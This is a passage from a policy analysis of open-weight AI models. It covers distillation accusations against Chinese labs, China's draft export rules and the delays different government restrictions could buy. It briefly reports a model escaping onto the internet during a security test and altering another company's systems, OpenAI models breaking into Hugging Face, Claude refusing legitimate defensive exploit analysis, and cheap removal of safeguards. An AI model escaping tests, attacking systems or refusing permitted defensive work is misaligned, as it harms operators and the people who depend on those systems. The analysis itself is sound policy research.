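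After reviewing these studies, Ho guesses that the rate is 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x. For the $1 million group, that means a wait of about two years, with a range from 14 months to more than six and a half years. A government can use two years as a working figure, but its plans should still work if the wait is only one year.

### If publication stopped

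The $50 million column helps explain why the release lag is so short. A developer that can spend half as much as the leader waits only three to eight months, close to the three to seven months in most measurements of the lag. The agreement may be partly coincidence, since the lag also depends on access to chips and on when a company chooses to publish. But a rich follower needs a far smaller fall in cost than a small group does.

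Published weights currently let small groups use new capabilities without waiting until they can afford to reproduce them. If every rich developer stopped publishing, small groups would get new capabilities mainly through the slower route in the table. For a capability that first cost $100 million, a group with $1 million would wait years instead of months. Theft, a leak, or a single rich developer resuming publication could shorten the wait again.

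The slower route might also become even slower. Small developers now fine-tune and distil open-weight models, and nobody can stop them from collecting the outputs of a model that runs on their own machines. Without new releases, the models available for them to distil would fall further behind the frontier each year.

### Would Chinese developers keep up without distillation?

How quickly rich followers catch up may depend on whether they can train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, and others asked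 it to grade answers, which also produces training material.

A second accusation followed in June. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, describes a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren in which Anthropic alleges that operators affiliated with Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Freifeld's request for comment.

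Anthropic claims that the Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on this extraction. In a separate policy paper, it says they have world-class talent but have stayed close by distilling American models and exploiting loopholes in chip export controls. As a competitor, Anthropic has an interest in this explanation, but its evidence that large-scale distillation took place is fairly detailed and includes shared payment methods and account data traced to particular researchers. MiniMax also redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, so it evidently valued the answers.

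None of this shows how much the answers improved the resulting models. Neither Anthropic's February post nor Freifeld's account of the letter mentions Z.ai, whose GLM models were among the strongest open-weight models of 2026. It may have distilled Claude without being caught, or learned from other models, or needed less help than Anthropic's explanation implies.

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, accepts that distillation gives Chinese developers some benefit, but thinks it unlikely to be the main reason they follow so quickly. It can speed up or replace some phases of training, mostly by supplying data, but it can't copy a whole model. The case for expecting them to keep up without it has five parts:

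1. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic doesn't sell to customers in China, yet the gap hasn't widened.
2. Chinese developers have made real improvements to training, and losing access to American models might push them to make more.
3. Once one developer has shown that something is possible, others can concentrate on it, as they did with reasoning models and coding agents.
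4. Fine-tuning, better surrounding software and more computation at the time of use all improve results without a large training run.
5. The main training methods are widely understood, and the leaders' job advertisements give away much of their plans.

The first argument is the weakest. If Anthropic is right about Alibaba, distillation continued on an even larger scale after Anthropic had tightened its defences. In that case, the gap stayed narrow while the defences were failing, and we can't infer from it what would happen if they worked.

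The second and third arguments are stronger. Toner also calls Chinese researchers genuinely innovative, and MIRI lists the same proof-of-concept effect among the reasons that catching up is quick. The fourth is true, but leaders can use the same techniques, so it is better evidence of when a fixed capability will arrive than of the size of the gap. The fifth is in some tension with the growing secrecy that Pilz and colleagues describe. Toner's testimony partly explains this, since a valuable training secret may fit into a sentence or two that a researcher could remember after leaving the company.

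The release lag after distillation stopped would show which side is right. American companies would have to block nearly all distillation for perhaps a year, long enough for Chinese developers to use up the answers they had already collected, while the supply of chips stayed about the same. If the lag on private tests then grew from six months to a year or more, Anthropic's explanation would look right. If the lag barely changed, distillation would have been only a convenience. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were offline for 18 days in June 2026, which was far too short to test this.

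Models that only vetted organisations can use offer an earlier test. Outsiders can't collect answers from such a model, so if open-weight models matched it as quickly as they match public ones, their developers would have done so without distilling it. The test is less reliable, though, because the developers could still have distilled related public models, which may share many of the restricted model's skills.

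## Judging whether the strongest developers will keep publishing weights

The release lag stays short only while developers close to the frontier keep publishing their weights, and few of them do. Chinese laboratories supply nearly all the world's up-to-date open models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, by the Stanford researcher Graham Webster. A handful of companies therefore decide how strong the best open model is, and the Chinese government could overrule nearly all of them. In October 2026 it drafted export rules that would cover their largest models. Chinese firms will most likely keep publishing mid-sized models and hold back more of their flagships, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one company, Alibaba.

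### Why firms give models away

A firm that publishes the weights of an expensive model usually lets competitors sell access to it, so the firm must expect some other benefit.

Start-ups mostly gain attention from publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that DeepSeek's sudden fame showed other Chinese start-ups how open release could attract investors and staff. He adds a reason specific to China, where American chip controls leave firms short of computing power, so they struggle to serve their users while also training the next model. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips.

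Open weights also help Chinese suppliers win trust abroad. A bank that would never send its records to a server in Hangzhou can run DeepSeek's model on its own machines. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, says that publishing weights and architectures has earned Chinese firms trust and worldwide adoption but cost them revenue. Moonshot tries to recover some of that revenue through its licence terms for large hosting businesses. Cheap open models also put pressure on the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic charge, and Webster thinks Chinese leaders may welcome this as a response to the chip controls.

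Other companies publish models to sell something else, which in Alibaba's case is cloud computing. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models from Hugging Face had passed one billion by January 2026, overtaking Meta's Llama family, and that outside developers had built 113,000 variations of the models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, argued that developers who ran small Qwen models locally would also rent computers from Alibaba for their production work.

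Nvidia sells chips, so it can profit whichever company's model people choose. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam describes the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia announced in March 2026 with the French developer Mistral, Perplexity, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab. The members pool research, data and computing power to build open frontier models. Joining probably lets a company of Mistral's size take part in training runs it could hardly afford alone.

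### Why they stop

Alibaba has begun to withhold the weights of its best models, which it can sell directly. In September 2025, Qwen3-Max became its first major model without public weights. According to Jordamøn, the company launched three closed models within three days in the spring of 2026 and promised open versions only in "developer-friendly sizes". Alibaba aims for $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, which requires growth of more than 40% a year. Publishing its flagship's weights would do little to help it reach that target, because rival cloud companies could host the model without paying Alibaba.

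The latest flagship, Qwen4-Max, also came without weights, although The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Alibaba promised smaller versions soon. Alibaba launched the model on 16 November 2026, the day after the consultation on the draft export rules closed, but it had begun withholding its flagships' weights thirteen months before the draft appeared. Webster read Alibaba's decision as company strategy rather than government influence because DeepSeek and Moonshot published new models in the spring of 2026. The draft may have reinforced a decision that Alibaba had already made.

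Meta's case suggests that income from another business doesn't guarantee openness either. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that Meta could afford to publish Llama because it didn't make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that more capable systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Webster notes that the leading American developers don't offer their best models openly.

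Chinese developers also worry about security. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, warned in November that models would become good enough at hacking, and before long at biology, to cause real damage, according to Ding and Anderson. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the hacking ability of recent models. Developers may feel able to keep publishing weights if they trust such measures, but otherwise they have a reason to sell access only.

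DeepSeek and Moonshot could follow Alibaba in withholding their flagship models. They publish weights partly because they need attention and lack the chips to serve everyone themselves, and both reasons weaken as a company gains customers and computing power. That shift would be gradual, and as far as outsiders can tell, neither company has yet withheld a flagship because of it.

### Beijing's signals in July

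In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had led meetings with developers about limiting foreign access to their models. Alibaba, Z.ai and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly took part. Two of the unnamed sources quoted by Transpacifica said participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open, and that these limits might apply only to future models. Webster thought this would make sense as a first step towards restriction but found it far from conclusive.

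On 17 July President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Webster disagrees with some observers' conclusion that China had committed itself to open weights, because Xi went on to call for efforts to "ensure security and controllability" and closed by asking for better protection against loss of control. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and hasn't yet decided how to balance them. Ten days after the speech, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.

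Beijing could have stopped that release, so Webster infers that officials did not regard Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 as an unacceptable risk. He thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests could change their minds, but doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the state already monitors Chinese online platforms closely and the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware.

### The draft rules of 16 October 2026

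In Announcement 48, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, counts six that the ministries would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence. A developer would need a licence to export a large model's core technology if the model met any one of three tests:

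1. Its training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights, important intermediate versions of the model, the source code, the architecture, and methods for training the model and running it faster.

The computation test would not cover any released model yet. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, puts the largest training runs behind released Chinese models at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The computation used to train the world's largest models has grown fivefold a year. At that rate, Chinese developers would reach the threshold in a year, but they are short of chips and will probably take longer.

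The size test would immediately cover four Chinese models that ChinaTalk lists as having more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek and Z.ai have models near or above 1 trillion and could pass 2 trillion with their next releases. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion.

Size is a reasonable measure for China because its developers often use mixture-of-experts models, which activate only a small part of their network for each piece of text. Training these models takes less computation than their size suggests, so a test based on computation alone would underrate them. But developers choose how many parameters a model has, and could stop at 1.9 trillion.

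The ranking test is the vaguest. A model could qualify through its overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or how often it is used worldwide. The draft doesn't name an organisation to do the ranking, and different rankings often produce different results. As ChinaTalk points out, counting use could cover a popular model that is far from the best.

A separate entry would also require a licence for models that developers have trained on China's "important data" and then offer as services. The cyberspace regulator defines this data broadly, as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exemptions. One is for models trained on important data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources. The other is for models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1%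 of the training data. It applies only if the data doesn't substantially improve core research capabilities in the field concerned, the developer takes the necessary security measures, and the model doesn't reproduce the data in its answers. A developer that qualifies for either exemption must still check the model against the three tests.

Accounts of this condition conflict. The Straits Times describes the controls as covering only models that are both trained on important data and above the size or ranking threshold, which would make the controls much narrower. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the data condition as separate from the threshold, and so does *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the international law firm Akin. The lawyers worked through the entries one by one, so their reading is safer.

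The announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the export with the Commerce Ministry, even if the transfer began before 16 October. The requirement covers selling the technology to a foreign owner, licensing its use abroad and passing control of it to a foreign entity, and the ministry can add other cases. Registration gives officials information but doesn't require their approval. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a system.

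### Does publishing weights need a licence?

The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so Kimi K3 and every older open model would be exempt. ChinaTalk observes that this exclusion also gives developers a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final. But a new model's weights are not public until the developer releases them, so the exclusion doesn't clearly cover the release itself.

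The ministry promises automatic licensing for new releases. Its Q&A, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), lists open-sourcing AI technology among the exports that would qualify, and these would be cleared more or less on filing. This implies that publishing a covered model counts as an export and that the developer would have to file something. It is unclear whether officials could then delay or refuse clearance. Shivam cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who told the *South China Morning Post* that nobody yet knows what immediate clearance will mean in practice.

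Akin describes automatic export licensing as available for restricted technologies, while the banned ones include AI that generates malicious code, meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure. If officials classed a general model with strong hacking skills as banned, its developer could not rely on an automatic licence to publish it.

Foreign customers could still use any restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface, because the ministry doesn't treat this as exporting the technology. Installing the same model on a foreign cloud company's servers would need a licence. The draft would therefore make selling access the easiest way to serve customers abroad, as Alibaba already wants to do with its flagship models.

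ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. The account's operators have an interest in reassuring people, and two registrations don't show how officials would treat a model they considered dangerous. But the report suggests that developers register open releases, and that the draft didn't immediately stop such releases.

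The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December, judging from English-language news coverage, so the registration duty probably still applies. Beijing's planning agency said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. These standards could restrict open releases even if the export rules don't.

### Three ways it could go

If releases continue, some capable models will be open, and most capabilities will reach the public within months of appearing in a closed model. On present evidence, though, the best models would still be closed. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* put the strongest Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

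The lag could also grow even if every developer keeps publishing. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Z.ai had expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one source said the rule could delay it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas computing power could stretch the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year.

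Suppose developers stop releasing the weights of models above a certain size, such as 2 trillion parameters. Some capable models would still be open, and they would keep improving, because better methods make models of a given size more capable. Developers could also distil large closed models into smaller open ones. The strongest general models would stay closed, so the best open models would fall further behind. But a size limit would be a poor defence against hacking. Z.ai has released no model above 2 trillion parameters, yet its GLM-5.3 has already turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. Only the ranking test or the entries on cyber tools would catch a model like that.

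Finally, if Chinese releases stopped altogether, the models already published would remain available and Western developers would supply new ones. The new models would probably be much weaker at first, since American open models have trailed Chinese ones. Nvidia has the chips and the commercial motive to close that gap, but might not be able to if the American government restricted open releases too. In that case, the claim that some capable models will be open would hold only for ageing ones. Any given capability could still eventually reach everyone, because the cost of reproducing it would keep falling, but small groups would wait years instead of months.

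A complete stop looks the least likely of the three. It would waste the adoption and goodwill that Chinese firms have built up, and the ministry's plans include special treatment for open-source work. As the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Beijing is allowing open releases for now while making clear that it can stop them. Alibaba has already partly stopped, for commercial reasons. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did the same, the second case would come about without any new rule.

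| What to watch | Releases continue | Releases stop above a threshold | Releases stop altogether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final catalogue | Automatic licences for all open releases | Case-by-case review of the largest or top-ranked models | No special treatment for open-source work |
| Licensing in practice | Clearance within days | Long waits or refusals for large models only | Refusals for small models too |
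| New flagships from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai | Weights at launch or within weeks | Paid access, with smaller open versions | Paid access only |
| Size of new open models | Some pass 2 trillion parameters | Many sit just below 2 trillion | No new Chinese open models |
| Smaller Qwen4 models | Alibaba publishes them | Alibaba publishes them | Alibaba drops the plan |

If GLM-5.5 doesn't appear at all, Z.ai may lack chips, but if Z.ai sells access to it for several months without publishing the weights, the company or the government has probably chosen to withhold them. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 are already out, so we can check them sooner. Ding and Anderson describe how the developers reduced these models' hacking skills, but not whether anyone can download the models.

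## Choosing where to restrict, and estimating the delay it buys

A government can try to restrict open-weight models at seven points: the sale of advanced chips, access to closed models for distillation, the theft of weights, the act of publication, hosting sites, rented computation, and business use of particular models. Once a model is published, a rule has to reach everyone with a copy rather than a small number of companies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

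The earlier estimates of reproduction costs suggest that a restriction delays a developer by roughly three to eight months if it halves the developer's computation, and by roughly ten months to two years if it cuts that computation to a tenth. The delay from restrictions on copying or using finished weights depends on how easily people get round them, and no similar formula exists for estimating it.

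### Advanced chips

Chip controls mainly affect companies that train large models, because training takes thousands of chips that few firms can make. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments treat these chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips were where the buyer had declared. A chip could also work out which country it was in from the delay of signals from several landmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to reduce smuggling but not end it. The Chip Security Act would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. It was moving through Congress in April, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

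Chinese developers have got round the controls in several ways. Some rented chips in other countries, which a US rule has restricted since 19 November. Others got chips from smugglers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US prosecution of a network that moved at least $160 million of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Washington has also changed its policy repeatedly. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and let sales resume in July. In January 2026 the department began to consider exports of the stronger H200 to China case by case.

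The evidence supports an estimated delay of months. The November rule may delay Z.ai's next model by a few months or more, and it might cut some developers' computation by much more than half. But Chinese developers stayed only months behind through several years of chip controls, and nobody can observe how far behind they would have been without the controls. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China's progress but can't secure a lasting American lead.

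Chip export restrictions hurt both Nvidia, which took a $5.5 billion charge over the H20 requirement, and countries with few chips of their own. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud companies offering AI chips in only 30 countries. Tighter licensing would make chips harder to get in the other countries, even though they have little to do with the contest between the US and China.

### Access to closed models

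To stop distillation, a closed developer has to recognise customers who are collecting answers to train another model. It can check identities, limit the number of questions and hide the model's reasoning. Governments can add penalties. In July the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese open-model developers over alleged theft, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). Developers who open new accounts under false names escape these measures, at least for a while, and so does anyone who distils a model that is already open.

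Restricting distillation probably delays followers by a few months, though nobody has measured the delay. The 16x and 6x estimates of yearly progress differ partly because only the higher one includes distilled models. At 6x instead of 16x, a follower with half the leader's budget needs about two more months to catch up, and one with a tenth needs five or six more. Distillation explains only part of the difference between the rates, so on these figures it accounts for less than those extra months. The delay would be longer if Anthropic is right about how heavily Chinese developers depend on distillation. Legitimate customers face more checks and get less informative answers as a result of the restrictions.

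The June 2026 directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a different purpose, but it shows how bluntly a government can restrict access. The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Khawam explains that the company couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It objected that the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

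A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners", and Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. In July, National Law Review reported that Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions. The government did not publish either letter.

The legal basis is uncertain too. Export controls usually apply when an item crosses a border, but Tech Policy Press points out that the weights of a hosted model never leave the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreign user's prompt. If courts decide it doesn't, Commerce would need new powers from Congress to do the same again.

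### Theft of weights

Better security at the leading companies preserves the existing lag between the release of closed models and comparable open-weight ones, which a thief could eliminate by posting the weights of a new closed model. It doesn't slow anyone who trains a model without stealing from those companies.

Hendrycks and colleagues would protect weights against terrorist groups and ideologically motivated employees, but would not try to keep out the most capable states. They think stopping every avenue of state espionage could take years and drive away much of the workforce, because Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. The more modest measures they propose include giving fewer employees access to weights, vetting staff more thoroughly and sharing intelligence about hackers.

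This is a reasonable priority if the worry is misuse by small groups. A state that steals weights for its own army has little reason to publish them, whereas an employee who believes AI should be free might publish them immediately. The plan does nothing about a rival government's use of a stolen model. For that, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence between states.

### The act of publication

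Publication is the last moment when a government can deal with a single company. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international agreement, much stronger than current law, not to release models whose dangerous abilities pass certain thresholds, such as the level of an expert virologist.

In the European Union, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not those in this class. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The largest Chinese open models probably qualify, since their biggest training runs used about twice that much computation. These rules don't forbid publication. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model, but that doesn't affect copies people already have.

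Gomes identifies a gap in these rules. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant, which the Commission judges largely by how much computation it uses. Removing a model's safeguards can take as few as ten training examples and cost less than 20 cents, so the most dangerous changes use far too little computation to count as significant.

The United States has a rule on exporting model weights, but it does not apply to companies that publish them openly. National Law Review explains that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 requires a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. By July 2026 it was planning a replacement but had not removed the text, so officials could start enforcing it again without notice.

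The government's voluntary testing programme apparently excludes open weights as well, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. His example is Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting that model from tests its closed predecessor would face. He would make the tests compulsory and ban any model that failed. American courts might object to a licensing system for weights on free-speech grounds. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any such system.

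An American ban on publishing model weights would cause almost no delay by itself, because the strongest open weights come from China. If China also used its draft export rules to stop releases, a group with $1 million would have to wait about two years, as estimated earlier. But everyone who now builds on open-weight models would lose access to new ones.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

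On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral, published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against "premature restrictions on open models". Google and OpenAI signed within days, leaving Anthropic the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They admit that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can inspect. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

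Many signatories would profit from this policy. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the large companies behind the letter have business interests in open models. Their case on competition is still strong, but their request for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" is weaker. A government can wait for evidence that a closed model causes harm and then order changes, but by the time such evidence arrives for an open model, it may be impossible to recall the copies.

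Anthropic replied on 27 July in a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian state will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression, whether or not it publishes the weights. He also worries about misuse of open models. He proposes chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

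Amodei also disputes the claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to build even in the best case. He would settle such questions by testing each model before release.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest here. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Amodei's denial covers only a ban on the whole category, so both accounts could be accurate. He proposes testing but doesn't specify what should happen to an open model that fails. He accepts that tests would have to be global to be effective, which requires Beijing's agreement. Without it, the tests would apply to American developers but not to Chinese ones such as Moonshot.

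### Hosting sites

MacCarthy argues that a ban on published weights is enforceable, contrary to the common view. Most people download models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on the servers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. If a dangerous model were banned, ordinary companies would avoid it much as they avoid stolen credit cards. He compares such a ban with laws against guns and child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

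This would work well against casual users. A site can easily block exact copies of a known file, but compression or a little fine-tuning changes the file, so a simple check will miss it. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of them modified versions of others. Sites outside American jurisdiction could also keep offering the model. MacCarthy acknowledges this and proposes cooperation with China.

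A ban on hosting a model would probably delay a determined person by no more than days or weeks while some copies remained in circulation. This estimate is a judgement, because no government has yet tried to remove a widely used model. The delay would be longer if the site had never hosted the model, because far fewer people would have copies to share. Banning only models that had failed a test would affect few people, but a broader ban would disrupt businesses that had built products on models they believed were legal.

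### Rented computation

Someone who has downloaded a large model still needs machines to run it. Developers can compress a model by storing each parameter in only 4 bits, and there are 8 bits in a byte, so the weights of Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion parameters, take up

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes,

or about 1.4 terabytes. A common type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Dividing 1,400 by 80 gives 17.5, so holding the weights takes at least 18 chips. Moonshot's published file is slightly larger and would need 20. The chips also need memory for the text the model is working on, and extra chips make it faster, which helps explain why Moonshot recommends so many more.

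A user with fewer chips can keep part of the model in ordinary computer memory, but the model will run slowly. An attempt at AISI's simulated network attack that used the full limit of 100 million tokens would take more than seven months at an average of five tokens a second. An attacker in a hurry will therefore rent chips from a cloud company, and governments could require these companies to identify their customers, keep records and refuse to run banned models. Modern Action's *US Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* lists a bill, H.R. 2683, that would bring remote access under American export-control law.

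These rules would be better at catching people who train large models than people who run them. Training a frontier model can occupy thousands of chips for months, while an attacker might need a few dozen for an afternoon. AISI put the cost of a full attempt with GLM-5.2 at about $46. Many ordinary businesses rent that many chips, so a threshold low enough to catch the attacker would also catch them. A cloud company can see the requests if it serves the model, but if it only rents out bare machines, it may not know which model its customer is running.

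Smaller models weaken the control much further. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs seven 80-gigabyte chips, which fit in one eight-chip server. A 30-billion-parameter model takes up about 15 gigabytes and can run on a good gaming graphics card. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed models at home, where no cloud company can monitor them. GLM-5.3 shows that a model much smaller than K3 can be dangerous.

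The delay therefore lasts until the capability fits on a machine that the attacker can own. Toner roughly estimates that this happens a couple of years after the capability first needed a world-class cluster. Two years is the longest delay one could defend for an attacker who can't get 18 chips any other way. The delay would be shorter if a developer distilled the skill into a small model. The rules would also reduce cloud customers' privacy and push some of them towards foreign providers. Gomes cites a count of 49 cloud regions with AI chips in the United States and China together and 52 in the rest of the world, so an agreement between those two governments would leave out about half of the regions.

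### Bans on business use

The New York Times reported that the White House preferred bans on particular Chinese models to a ban on all of them. A ban on use by American companies would bind those that obey the law, but Amodei objects that attackers are unlikely to be among them. The delay to an attacker is therefore close to zero. A ban could still protect the companies if the models contain hidden flaws or send data abroad, but that is a different aim and needs its own evidence.

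A ban could do a lot of harm. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled roughly 61% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter, a large service that passes requests to many models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares a ban with the heavy American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it argues have raised prices and reduced choice and innovation at home. It also predicts that other countries would retaliate.

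Brookings describes a case in which a ban would have hurt defenders. After two OpenAI models broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face asked Claude models to help analyse the attack. They refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an exploit like launching one. Hugging Face then turned to a version of GLM-5.2 and made progress. Developers of closed models could fix this problem by loosening restrictions for trusted defenders, but they hadn't done so for Hugging Face when it needed help.

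A government can also discourage use without a formal ban. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that agencies need only issue guidance that creates enough legal risk for regulated companies to avoid the models, according to LeMagIT's *Défense de l'IA open weight* (2026). He added that the guidance needn't be very well justified. Companies would then lose useful models without any official having to show that they were dangerous.

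### Checking whether a control works

A restriction should come with a measurement that could lead to its repeal. Many of the signs below would appear within a year.

| Point of control | Delay the evidence supports | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | 3–8 months if developers lose half their computation | Chinese flagships keep appearing on schedule |
| Access for distillation | Probably a few months | Bulk collection stops but the lag on private tests doesn't grow |
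| Theft of weights | Preserves the present lag | A closed model's weights appear online |
| Publication, US rule alone | Almost none | Chinese releases match closed models as quickly as before |
| Publication, US and China | About two years for a group with $1 million | A developer elsewhere publishes an equally capable model |
| Hosting sites | Days or weeks for a determined user | Altered copies stay easy to find |
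| Rented computation | At most about two years, for the largest models | A model that fits on one chip passes the same test |
| Business use | Almost none for attackers | Companies stop using the model but criminals don't |

The delays from different restrictions don't simply add together, because an attacker who can already run a small model at home loses no time when a cloud company starts checking customers' identities.

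### Does restriction push use out of sight?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restriction can make matters worse. If people lose legal access to a model and have no supervised alternative, some will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or unapproved tools, and the authorities will know less about how AI is being used. Gomes adds that poorer countries would lose one of their few ways to build their own AI.

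His evidence shows that evasion happens. Besides the smuggling case, he cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But neither example shows that a restriction failed to reduce total use or that harm increased. The Gartner figure is about employees who ignored workplace rules, so it is weak evidence about criminals, who were already hiding their activity.

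MacCarthy and Gomes may both be right, because a ban could sharply cut the number of users while making the remaining ones harder to monitor. Whether that is an improvement depends on the danger. Having fewer users reduces the harm if many careless users each do a little, but the loss of visibility matters more if the fear is one group with a pathogen.

Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* adds that restrictions would prevent American researchers from examining models that the rest of the world still used. An exemption for security researchers and government evaluators would solve much of that problem. Gomes proposes building checks into chips to prove what kind of work they are doing, with oversight by an international body. He also suggests monitored cloud services with subsidised access, which could start sooner because they don't require replacing the chips already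 in use.

### Encryption, uranium and proposals for a halt

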